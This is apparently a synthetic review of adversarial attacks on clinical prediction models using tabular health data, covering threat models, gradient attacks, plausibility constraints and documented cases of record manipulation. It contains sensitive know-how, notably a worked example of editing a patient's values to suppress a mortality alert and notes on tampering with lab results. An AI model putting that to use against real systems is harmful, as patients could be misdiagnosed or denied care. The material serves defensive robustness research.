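# Adversarial Robustness of Clinical Prediction Models on Tabular Health Data

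## Clinical prediction models and how small input changes can mislead them

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that turns a patient's recorded characteristics into an estimated risk, such as the chance of dying in hospital or of having diabetes. Its inputs are usually tabular health data, which are named fields that hold laboratory values, diagnosis codes or questionnaire answers, rather than scans or free text. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a model's output stays correct when somebody deliberately alters those inputs or its training data.

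Research on how small input changes mislead models came to medicine from computer security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology reference from the US standards institute NIST, trace attacks on spam filters to 2004 and effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. Most research since then has used images. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, were the first to treat attacks on tabular data as a general problem, and they used credit data. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, searched for new attacks on tabular models and kept 53 studies. Of these, 19 were on cybersecurity, five were on finance, and none were categorized as health care. Their search required the phrase "tabular data", so it would have missed work on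 health records that used other words.

### From a record to a decision

The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* defines a multivariable prediction model as any combination of two or more predictors that estimates a person's probability of having a condition (diagnosis) or developing one (prognosis). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives EuroSCORE II for heart surgery, the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures as well-known examples. Researchers produced at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic alone.

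The output is a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide what to do with it. The usual rule is to intervene if the risk is at or above a threshold t. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive t from the costs of being wrong:

t = C / (C + B)

Here C is the harm of an unneeded intervention and B is the benefit of a needed one. Their example is ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours. They set the harm of a false alarm at 5 and the benefit of a correct detection at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold, ADNEX detects 98% of cancers and correctly identifies 61% of benign tumours as benign. At a threshold of 50%, the figures are 76% and 90%.

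How much the threshold matters depends on how a hospital uses the score. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* distinguishes assistive tools, which show a probability and leave the decision to the clinician, from directive ones, which recommend a test or treatment. A small change that moves a score across the threshold can cancel a directive tool's recommendation, but a clinician who sees 19% instead of 21% on an assistive tool will probably make much the same decision.

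### Forms of data and families of model

The simplest input is one row per patient. ADNEX takes nine fields, including age, tumour diameter and the level of a blood marker. Intensive-care models often take a grid with one row per hour and one column per vital sign or laboratory test, so a two-day stay can contain thousands of numbers. Other models take a patient's history as a sequence of visits, each a set of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes. A code is either present or absent, so it cannot change by a small amount such as 2%. The last form comes from national health surveys, where most fields are answers chosen from a short list ("good", "fair", "poor") and only a few, such as weight, are measurements.

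Logistic regression is the oldest of the common model families. It multiplies each field by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum s (the log-odds), and converts s into a risk with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Boosted trees, for which XGBoost and LightGBM are the standard software, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree is a chain of tests such as "creatinine above 1.5?", so most small changes to a field leave the risk unchanged, but one that crosses a test's threshold makes it jump. Neural networks pass the fields through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and some designs take hourly grids and visit sequences directly as input.

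Tabular foundation models are the newest family. Developers train one large network in advance, and the user then gives it a table D of past patients with known outcomes and the new patient x. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes this as a map from (D, x) to a prediction that leaves the network's parameters unchanged. TabPFN, the best-known line, was trained on synthetic tables. Its third version accepts up to a million training rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), and the reference list of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) includes TabFM, a rival that Google introduced in June 2026. TabPFN's developers count 98 published uses in health and the life sciences in *TabPFN-3* (2026), and *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) cites early prediction of acute kidney injury among the clinical ones. Because the table of past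 patients is an input at prediction time, anyone who can edit it can change predictions without retraining the network.

The best-performing model family depends on the data. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes tabular foundation models as often matching or beating boosted trees, which long led on tabular data. Boosted trees still seem to be ahead on intensive-care records. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree model XGBoost scores 0.819 on the hospital database MIMIC and 0.792 on the multi-hospital database eICU (1 is perfect), while the foundation model TabPFN-3 scores 0.792 and 0.759. TabPFN-3 leads on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets, but by margins smaller than the reported spread. An evaluation that attacks only neural networks therefore leaves out models that hospitals have good reason to use.

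### Attacks and how researchers count them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model errs on it. In the formal version that Dyrmishi and colleagues give, a record x has true label y and the model is f. The altered record x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The bars stand for a distance, and the limit ε is the perturbation budget. Three distances are common: the largest change to any single field (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance over all fields (ℓ2), and the number of changed fields (ℓ0). The budget can also be measured in money or effort.

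Submitting such an input to a finished model is an evasion attack. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the resulting model is itself faulty. One kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a record contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The next section discusses who might be able to carry out these attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked records on which the output changes as the attacker wants, and robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Both depend on which records are in the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an attack then flips 200 of those 800 while the 200 it originally misclassified stay wrong. The success rate is 25% among the patients originally classified correctly, or 40% if every wrong prediction after the attack is counted as a success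 and divided by all 1,000 patients. Robust accuracy across all 1,000 is 60%. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when the attack starts from correctly classified records.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 75% success rate for an attack against a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset. That rate was probably close to the highest possible, so it doesn't show that the model partly resisted the attack. The model's ordinary accuracy was 77%, and the two figures are also close on the paper's other datasets. The likely reason is that the attack reversed nearly every prediction, which turned the already wrong ones right.

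AUROC, the usual measure of a risk model's quality, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. It depends only on this ranking, not on an alert threshold, so it barely changes when a handful of patients' scores move from just above the threshold to just below it.

### Two gradient methods

The standard attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters. (With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs.) Parameters allow the attacker to compute a gradient, which gives for each field the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

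x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, which measures its error on record x with true label y, and θ is the model's parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction, so a single step moves every field up or down by the same amount ε.

For logistic regression, the most damaging change within the budget moves every field by ε in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong answer. The score is a weighted sum, so it shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of fields. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the weakness of image models this way, since hundreds of tiny pixel changes add up. In a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A record with five or ten fields has far fewer terms to add up, so each field has to move further to shift the score by the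 same amount.

Curved models need more care, since the best direction changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use projected gradient descent, which repeats the same step at a smaller size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

After each step, the projection Π moves the record back inside the budget if it has left it. Many versions start from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time, so they conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. Their evidence comes only from images. Neither method works on boosted trees, because their output changes in steps and has no useful gradient. He and colleagues left XGBoost out of their 2024 tests for that reason. Such models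 may still be vulnerable, but the attacker has to search without gradients.

### A worked patient

The following example score has invented weights, and no hospital uses it. It uses five fields to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital and raises an alert at 20%. This threshold suits a ward willing to accept four false alarms for each true one. The model measures each numerical field in standard deviations (SD) from the average patient, multiplies it by a weight, and adds a constant of −2.95.

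| Field | Patient | Average (SD) | Weight | Adds to log-odds | Change that alone brings the risk to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 years | 65 (15) | +0.60 | 0.36 | 2.7 years younger |
| Systolic pressure | 104 mmHg | 120 (20) | −0.50 | 0.40 | 4.3 mmHg higher |
| Creatinine | 1.60 mg/dL | 1.20 (0.50) | +0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 mg/dL lower |
| Sodium | 134 mmol/L | 138 (4) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.7 mmol/L higher |
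| Smoking | yes (1) | – | +0.30 | 0.30 | "yes" to "no" overshoots, to 17.1% |

The contributions add up to 1.67, the log-odds come to −1.28, and the risk is 21.8%. The alert threshold of 20% corresponds to log-odds of −1.386, so an attacker has to lower the log-odds by a little over 0.106 to suppress the alert.

Age has the largest weight and would need the smallest shift in SD to turn the alert off, but a birth date is fixed. Of the three measurements, systolic pressure needs the smallest shift, at 0.21 SD. At 108 mmHg the risk is still 20.1%, but at 109 mmHg it falls to 19.7% and the alert turns off. Two readings from the same arm a few minutes apart can easily differ by that much.

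Spreading the change across several fields makes the change to each one smaller. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, gives the general formula. For a linear score, with distance measured as the largest change to any single field, the smallest change is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For pressure, creatinine and sodium, that is 0.106/1.20, or 0.089 SD each, which raises pressure by 1.8 mmHg, lowers creatinine by 0.044 mg/dL and raises sodium by 0.35 mmol/L. The fast gradient sign method gives the same record if ε is 0.089 and only those three fields may change.

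But nobody could enter that record, because sodium is recorded in whole numbers. Rounding all three fields to the nearest permitted value (106, 1.56 and 134) brings the risk back to 20.3%, and the alert stays on. To turn it off, the attacker has to round away from the original values, to 106, 1.55 and 135, which gives a risk of 19.2%.

This patient's prediction was easy to change because the score was already close to the threshold. Wynants and colleagues point out that every threshold has such patients on either side, with or without an attacker. If the starting risk were 60%, the same three fields would each have to change by about 1.5 SD (30 mmHg, 0.75 mg/dL and 6 mmol/L). An attack's success rate on a whole dataset therefore depends partly on how many patients have scores near the threshold.

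### Why images are a poor guide

Unlike pixels, tabular fields do not all share one scale. The worked example used standard deviations to compare mmHg with mmol/L, but other choices are just as common. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) rescales each numerical field so that its observed range runs from 0 to 1. If sodium in a dataset runs from 110 to 170 mmol/L, a budget of 0.1 permits a change of 6 mmol/L, whereas 0.1 SD in the worked example is 0.4 mmol/L. Two studies that both report ε = 0.1 may therefore have tested very different attacks.

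Fields also differ in whether they can change at all, and many depend on one another. Laboratories calculate estimated kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, so an attack that lowers only the creatinine value makes the record inconsistent.

A small change to a patient's record can change the correct prediction, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a koala still shows a koala. If a patient's blood pressure really rises from 104 to 109, the lower score is correct. The altered record is an adversarial example only because it no longer describes the actual patient, and measuring the distance between the two records cannot establish that. Dyrmishi and colleagues make a similar point about loans, where changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field but may rightly change the decision.

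Image researchers keep changes small so that people will not notice them. In their 2024 study, He and colleagues show the same attack on a koala photograph, where it is invisible, and on a diabetes record, where anyone comparing the original and altered rows would spot it at once. Ballet and colleagues stress instead that most people cannot tell whether a row is right by looking at it. Both points are true, but the second is closer to hospital practice, because a nurse or an auditor normally has only the altered row. They would detect a forgery from a value that looks wrong for the patient, however close it is to the original. Ballet and colleagues therefore weight each change by how closely an expert would check the field, which they estimate from the field's correlation with the outcome. On average, their altered records were 1.7 times further from the originals than DeepFool's in unweighted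 distance, but closer in weighted distance. They used four credit datasets, so their results don't show whether correlation is a good proxy for what a clinician checks.

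## Who could attack a clinical prediction model, and with what access

A threat model sets out how attackers differ: what they want, what they know about the model, which data they can change, and whether they act while the model is being trained or once it is in use. In the worked example, a nurse could easily enter the patient's blood pressure as 109 instead of 104. The patient could hardly change that reading but could lie about smoking. A criminal abroad would have to break into the hospital's network before changing the reading.

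Which experiments matter depends on who could attack the model and with what access. A gradient-based attack that changes every field requires the model's parameters and write access to the whole record. Few people in a hospital have both, so the attack's success rate is a poor estimate of what a nurse or a patient could achieve.

### A taxonomy of attackers

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on health-care AI, lists five kinds of attacker: patients, health-care practitioners, companies that supply machine-learning services, third-party organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs to a finished model. Some attackers can also query the model or see its explanations, which list the fields that raised or lowered a patient's score. Developers add explanations so that clinicians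 will trust the result, but an attacker can also use them to choose which fields to edit.

The survey places gray-box knowledge between white-box and black-box access. A gray-box attacker lacks the model's parameters but has similar data or a similar model, and can use it to train a surrogate model for preparing the attack. Attackers may target integrity (causing wrong outputs), confidentiality (stealing patient data or the model) or availability (making the model perform too poorly to use). Evasion attacks and backdoors target integrity.

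Chang and colleagues collected 101 papers from ten years of security and AI research and compared their subjects with those of 3,162 articles from five years of major medical journals. Of the security studies, 43.8% examine evasion and 41.1% involve image diagnosis. About 2%, or two papers, involve disease risk prediction, and both examine evasion. In one, the attack replaces codes in health records. In the other, it targets a model that predicts cancer susceptibility from genetic and molecular data.

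The 2% is probably a little low for clinical prediction models as a whole, because the survey files a few papers on health records under other headings. For example, it files a study that plants a backdoor in a model for intensive-care admission under "cross-modal diagnostics". Chang and colleagues point out that hospital data are mostly private and that ethical concerns limit tests on live systems, so most of this research uses public datasets in a laboratory. Such research can show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries one.

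### What each attacker can reach

Patients rarely have access to the software, but they supply some of its inputs. They report their symptoms, smoking, drinking and pain, and in remote consultations they may also report their weight or blood pressure. Most fields in models built on national health surveys are self-reported. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide a stigmatized condition, or exaggerate a condition to move up a surgery waiting list. Most patients never see the model's score, so they have less than black-box access. Published scoring systems are an exception, since anyone can look up the weights. If the scoring system in the worked example were public, the patient could work out that denying smoking turns off the alert.

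Clinicians, including nurses, enter or confirm most of the record, including vital signs, diagnoses and drugs. They usually have black-box access. A doctor who corrects a value and watches the score change has in effect queried the model, and can do so repeatedly. Medical coders, who turn clinical notes into diagnosis and procedure codes for billing, control fewer fields and mostly work after the visit. Their codes arrive too late to affect a deterioration alert during that visit, but they feed models that use a patient's history and go directly into insurers' models.

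Insurers may have the most money at stake, according to Chang and colleagues, but they have little access to hospital models and would probably need an accomplice. An insurer is at least as likely to be the target as the attacker, because many insurers run models that check claims for fraud, and hospitals write those claims.

A company that supplies a model may control the training data, the parameters and the software that receives patient records. It could misuse that control, although security researchers usually assume that such a company is "honest but curious", meaning that it might look at patient data but will not tamper with the model. Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health record (EHR) software, asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of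 Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion admitted taking the kickbacks and in 2020 agreed to pay $145 million. It did not need adversarial examples, and a vendor with similar control would have little reason to search for them, because it could change the rule applied to patient records without altering the records.

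Outside criminals start with no access to the model or its data. They get in through phishing emails or unpatched software, and what they can then change depends on which system they reach. Laboratory results are exposed because hospital systems exchange them in a message format called HL7, often without encryption or passwords.

UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes a demonstration in which doctors and computer scientists placed a computer between a laboratory machine and a record system, intercepted blood results and altered them before passing them on. The team made normal results indicate diabetic ketoacidosis, which doctors treat with insulin, or very low potassium, which they treat with a potassium infusion. Either treatment could kill a healthy patient. The team used a test network it had built, not a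 working hospital's. The demonstration didn't include a prediction model, but any model that read laboratory values from that record would have received the same false numbers.

### The argument from fraud

The best-known argument that people will attack medical models is that they can make money by doing so. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) made this argument after fooling three medical image classifiers, and *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) developed it for a policy audience. US insurers pay hospitals and doctors largely according to the codes on a claim, and they increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims look wrong. Whoever writes the codes therefore gains from finding inputs that the algorithm accepts, and many already adjust codes for money.

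The most common adjustment is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service related to the one performed. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that US medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011, and a finding that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. These figures are old, and nobody can count undetected fraud directly. Prosecutors' figures are firmer but much smaller. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 US enforcement action with 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in actual losses.

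Some changes to billing codes alter an insurer's decision without any false statement. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues found that the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse payment. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Finlayson called billing games of this general kind "proto-adversarial attacks" in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

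In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed apply the fraud argument to models that use health records. They add that deploying a vulnerable model would be unethical even if an attack is unlikely. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, by contrast, think holding back useful algorithms until they are resilient might do more harm than good. The likelihood of an attack matters a great deal when choosing between these positions.

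Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, offer a way to reason about that likelihood. An attacker who starts from record x uses the altered record x* only if

g(x*) − c(x, x*) ≥ τ

Here g is the gain if the attack works, c is the cost of making the change, and τ is the smallest profit that makes the attempt worthwhile. The attacker can also subtract the expected loss from getting caught. In an invented example, an upcoded visit brings in an extra $60 and the penalty for detection is $20,000. If auditors catch one such claim in 1,000, the expected penalty is $20 and the fraud is profitable, but if they catch one in 200, the expected penalty is $100 and the attacker loses money on average. Better auditing can therefore stop this attack without any change to the model.

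Fraud is good evidence of motive for attacks on models that control payment, because a false code on a claim earns money. Attacks on models that predict deterioration or death need a different motive, such as access to a scarce treatment that the score allocates, because a false blood pressure that turns off a ward alert usually earns nothing.

### When editing the record is enough

The main objection to taking this threat seriously is that someone who can edit a record can often get what they want without misleading a model. A fraudster can bill for a visit that never took place. A criminal who wants to harm a patient can change a potassium result and let the doctors react to it, as in the UC San Diego demonstration.

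In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that a fraudster could submit a real image from a patient who has the disease instead of perturbing one. They replied that X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer can check whether an image belongs to the right patient, and a slightly perturbed image of that patient would still pass. This reply mostly fails for tabular data. Five laboratory values don't identify anyone, so a fraudster can copy them from a sicker patient and get a consistent record without searching for a perturbation. An auditor could compare the copied values with the patient's earlier results, but real results also change as an illness progresses.

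The objection is much weaker when the model itself makes the decision. If a score sets a patient's place on a waiting list, editing the record and misleading the model are the same act. The objection is also weaker when an algorithm screens for fraud, because a false record then has to get past it. Finlayson and colleagues also describe billing codes that are individually true but together bring an unusually high payment. A billing team that wants to stay truthful can't invent a visit, so it benefits from searching through the permitted combinations.

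Even an attacker who intends to mislead the model may not need an algorithm. Searching by computer helps most when a model has many fields, its weights are unknown and the altered record must also pass other checks. If the model has three inputs and a public formula, a doctor can work out what to change by hand. Kireev and colleagues would still count this as an attack, since they require only that the altered record be feasible, affordable and successful.

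### Documented manipulation of clinical systems

The closest documented case is the manipulation of liver waiting lists in Germany, which became public in 2012. Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates donor organs in Germany and several nearby countries, ranked patients with MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a score that estimates how urgently a patient needs a liver. Its inputs are bilirubin, creatinine and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. The standard formula at the time was

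MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The score caps creatinine at 4 mg/dL and uses that maximum for any patient on regular dialysis. A patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 mg/dL scores 15. A false dialysis entry raises that patient's score to 28.

Several hospitals' records contained this kind of entry. In Leipzig, records wrongly listed about 37 patients as needing dialysis, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*. The Irish Times' *Doctor allegedly manipulated organ transplant lists* reported that liver patients in Göttingen were recorded as having fictional kidney problems, and that inconsistencies in the false data exposed the practice. Auditors then examined all 24 German liver transplant programmes for 2010 and 2011. They found signs of systematic and deliberate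 misstatements at four, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*.

The doctors involved had about as much access as an attacker can have without owning the model. The formula was public, and transplant staff could enter data directly into Eurotransplant's database. Zeier adds in *The Silence of Organizations* (2021) that few people knew enough about the field to notice a false entry, and that no outside body checked the programmes until 2012. In most centres, transplant coordinators now enter the data, and the treating doctors no longer have access.

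Zeier, who heads a university kidney department, thinks money was not a major reason. He blames the shortage of organs, the pressure of caring for dying patients, competition between centres and strict hierarchies. Healthcare in Europe's *Organ donation* points instead to surgeons' pay, which then depended on the number of operations. Both could be true, but a doctor who lies to save a patient is a different attacker from a fraudster, and fines aimed at profit may not deter such a doctor.

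A heart surgeon interviewed by the German broadcaster DW criticised the liver system because only a few laboratory values matter much. Having fewer inputs does make a record easier to falsify by hand, but more inputs can make an algorithmic attack easier, as they do with images.

In 2015, a court acquitted the former head of transplant surgery in Göttingen, ruling that the alleged acts were not punishable under the law at the time. The Federal Court of Justice later confirmed the acquittal, according to Verrel (2020).

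A more recent transplant case remains an allegation. In January 2026, US prosecutors charged a Houston surgeon with making false statements in records that left patients on the liver waiting list but unable to receive offers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*. Law & Crime reports that one entry required the donor to be a toddler weighing 300 pounds. MDLinx's *Doctor accused of faking records to block patients' liver transplants* reports that the indictment gives no motive. These entries set matching criteria and did not feed a risk score, but if the reports are right, a live clinical database accepted an impossible value.

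None of these cases appears to involve an attack algorithm. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. No confirmed attack on a deployed clinical prediction model seems to have come to light since, although incident databases or hospitals' internal reports could contain one. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would look like any other wrong prediction. Geller (2026) also reports in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* that security teams are stretched too thin to monitor all the AI their organisations adopt.

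### What AI-assisted break-ins change

Attackers often break into hospital computer systems, and AI is making some of that work easier. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. It also reports that the security company SonicWall recorded 264,000 alerts about attacks on UK health-care providers in the first five months of 2026, ten times the total for 2025. The second figure mostly measures attempts, since an alert does not mean that a break-in succeeded.

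In EIN Presswire's *FBI Co-deputy Director Andrew Bailey discusses current cyber and physical threats*, Bailey says attackers now use AI to automate reconnaissance and intrusion, which frees them to do other things at the same time. He says health care was the most frequent target among critical infrastructure sectors in 2025. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* also ranks health care first and describes the hackers as increasingly AI-enabled.

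In Kireev and colleagues' terms, automation lowers the cost c. More outsiders can reach a hospital's databases, where they could edit laboratory values or copy past records to train a surrogate model. The gain g has not obviously risen. The harm in these reports comes from disruption, such as diverted ambulances and postponed operations, and Bailey attributes most of the ransomware to groups that sell attacks as a service. An attacker who wants a ransom needs the hospital to notice the attack. An attacker who quietly changes a risk score gains nothing unless somebody pays for it or the attacker wants to hurt a particular patient. The UC San Diego team thought heads of state and celebrities were more likely targets than the general public.

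### Security and reliability

Attack algorithms are also useful when there is no attacker. A developer can use them to check whether a typing error, a badly fitted blood-pressure cuff or a mix-up of units could change a prediction, by searching for the worst such error. For example, *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* followed nine laboratory tests from one institution's records to another's and found inconsistent units and reference ranges that did not result from tampering.

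Reliability and security require different tests. A security test should change only the fields a particular attacker can reach, while a reliability test should include every field that can be wrong, even one no attacker would touch, and account for how often each error happens.

A worst-case search ignores how often an error would occur by chance. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that the noise in their adversarial images would almost never arise by accident, so it shows that someone can manipulate the model, not that the model is unreliable in ordinary use. Suppose a linear score has k fields of equal weight w, and each field is off by ε. An attacker who chooses the direction of every error moves the score by kwε. If the directions are random and independent, the score typically moves by only √k · wε. The worst case is therefore √k times the typical one, or about 2 times for five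 fields and 50 times for an intensive-care grid of 2,500 numbers. This means a worst-case search greatly overstates the likely effect of random errors on a long record, though it is a tolerable guide for a short one.

A worst-case test can also be too optimistic, because real errors are sometimes huge. The creatinine of 1.60 mg/dL in the worked example equals 141 µmol/L. If a system read the 141 as mg/dL, the example score would put the patient's risk of death at almost 100%. No small perturbation budget includes that error, so a model could pass the test and still fail when laboratories use different units. Replaying errors that hospitals make would be a better test of reliability.

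The table lists the access each attacker usually has when robustness is treated as a security problem. Chang and colleagues caution that attackers can work together, and an insider who can edit records and a vendor who knows the model's parameters would have far more power together than either would alone.

| Attacker | Access to the model | Fields they can edit | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | None, or the full formula if the score is public | Symptoms, habits, readings taken at home | Hide a stigmatised condition or move up a waiting list |
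| Clinician or nurse | Sees scores and can often change an entry and look again; full formula if public | Most of the record | Get treatment for their own patients, or extra income |
| Medical coder | Often sees only whether the insurer pays | Diagnosis and procedure codes | Higher payments and fewer rejected claims |
| Insurer | Full for its own models, little for a hospital's | Its own claims data | Lower payments |
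| Model vendor | Full | Training data, parameters and sometimes incoming records | Sales, or payment from a third party |
| Outside criminal | None at first; stolen records could train a surrogate | Whatever the compromised system stores or transmits, such as laboratory results | Ransom, theft or harm to a chosen patient |

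## What makes an altered patient record believable

An attacker who can edit a record has to enter values that the software accepts and that no nurse or auditor questions. A plausibility constraint is a rule that an altered record must satisfy to pass for a real patient's record. A study without such rules counts attacks that no hospital system would accept, so it makes a model look weaker than it is. Rules that are too strict make the model look stronger than it is, because they exclude records that a real attacker could use.

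### Kinds of plausibility constraint

In the table, x is the original record, x′ is the altered one, and a subscript marks one field or one visit. In the last row, p(x′) is how common such a record is among real patients, and q is the minimum chosen for p(x′).

| Constraint | Formal statement | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed field | x′ᵢ = xᵢ | Date of birth stays the same |
| Type and range | x′ᵢ ∈ Dᵢ, the set of permitted values | Sodium is a whole number from 100 to 180 mmol/L |
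| Derived field | x′ⱼ = g(other fields of x′) | Body mass index (BMI) is weight divided by height squared |
| Conditional rule | If A(x′), then B(x′) | A patient on regular dialysis has a diagnosis of kidney disease |
| Consistency over time | R(x′ₜ, x′ₜ₊₁) holds for every pair of visits | The number of previous admissions never falls |
| Joint distribution | p(x′) ≥ q | Haemoglobin and haematocrit rise and fall together |

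Which fields are fixed depends on the attacker as well as on biology. Patients can't change their blood group, but a clerk can enter the wrong one. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024), a domain expert judged that an attacker could change 45 of the 74 fields in an intensive-care dataset. Fixing too many fields makes a model look safer than it is. Dyrmishi and colleagues found five studies that let attacks change only fields with little functional effect, and they warn that this may weaken the attacks.

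A field's permitted range can come from physiology or from the lowest and highest values in the training data. A range taken from the data excludes any future patient with a more extreme value. Categorical fields need a further rule. Neural networks often receive a question with four possible answers as four fields, exactly one of which must be 1 and the rest 0. An attack that treats these fields as ordinary numbers can return a patient whose health is 0.7 "good" and 0.3 "poor".

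BMI is a derived field, so it has to match the recorded height and weight. A patient who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 26.1. If an attack lowers the weight to 70 kg, the BMI has to fall to 22.9. Record software often calculates BMI automatically, so a nurse who enters a false weight gets a matching BMI without further effort, but someone who alters the stored data afterwards has to change both fields. The rule also needs some tolerance, since a real record may contain a BMI calculated from an older height.

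Rules about change over time often need exceptions. A drop in creatinine from 6 to 2.5 mg/dL in four hours looks impossible unless the patient had dialysis during that time. Models that read sequences of diagnosis codes need separate rules, such as ones based on hierarchies of related codes, which a later section covers.

A record can satisfy every written rule and still look wrong. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) measure nearly the same thing. Suppose their correlation ρ is 0.9, and let a and b be a patient's two values in standard deviations (SD) from the average. A common measure of how odd the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

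D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both values are 1.5 SD above average, D² is 2.4. If one is 1.5 SD above and the other 1.5 SD below, D² is 45, although each value alone is common. With normally distributed fields, only 5% of real patients exceed 6.0. Any cut-off on D² excludes some real patients, probably including many of the sickest, whose results are the most unusual.

### What published attacks check

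Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 address whether the altered records are feasible, eight ignore it, and one leaves it for future work. The most common check, used in 38 studies, is whether values have permitted types and ranges. Thirty-three studies hold some fields fixed, 28 deal with relations between fields, and only 13 do all three.

Almost half of the attacks could therefore produce a patient whose BMI contradicts their weight, if the data contained both fields. Not every dataset did. Kireev and colleagues, for example, avoided fields that depend on one another to keep their experiments simple. That is reasonable for testing a method, but intensive-care records contain many such fields.

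The counts also include studies that did very little to qualify. Eleven studies consider plausibility in the stricter sense, meaning whether a record would look realistic to an expert, but two of them only rounded whole-number fields and kept values within a range. The review has no separate category for consistency over time.

Thirteen studies try to preserve relations between fields without stating any rules. Most use generative models, which are supposed to pick up these relations as they learn to produce realistic rows. This is a weak guarantee. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the rows from such models broke known rules.

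### Rules from experts and rules from data

Nineteen of the reviewed studies explicitly enforce relations between fields. Researchers wrote the rules by hand in 14 of them and extracted the rules from data in the other five, one of which also used manual inspection. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) expresses such rules in a small formal grammar and assigns a penalty for breaking each one. For BMI, the penalty could be the difference between the recorded value and the value calculated from height and weight. The next section explains how attacks use these penalties.

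Experts may include a rule for BMI but forget one for the anion gap, which laboratories calculate by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. One edit to the worked patient raised sodium from 134 to 135. If the record also held an anion gap, that edit would make the record inconsistent, but it would still pass the experts' rules. Longer lists of rules reduce this risk. One system for national health survey data, covered in a later section, has 247 rules.

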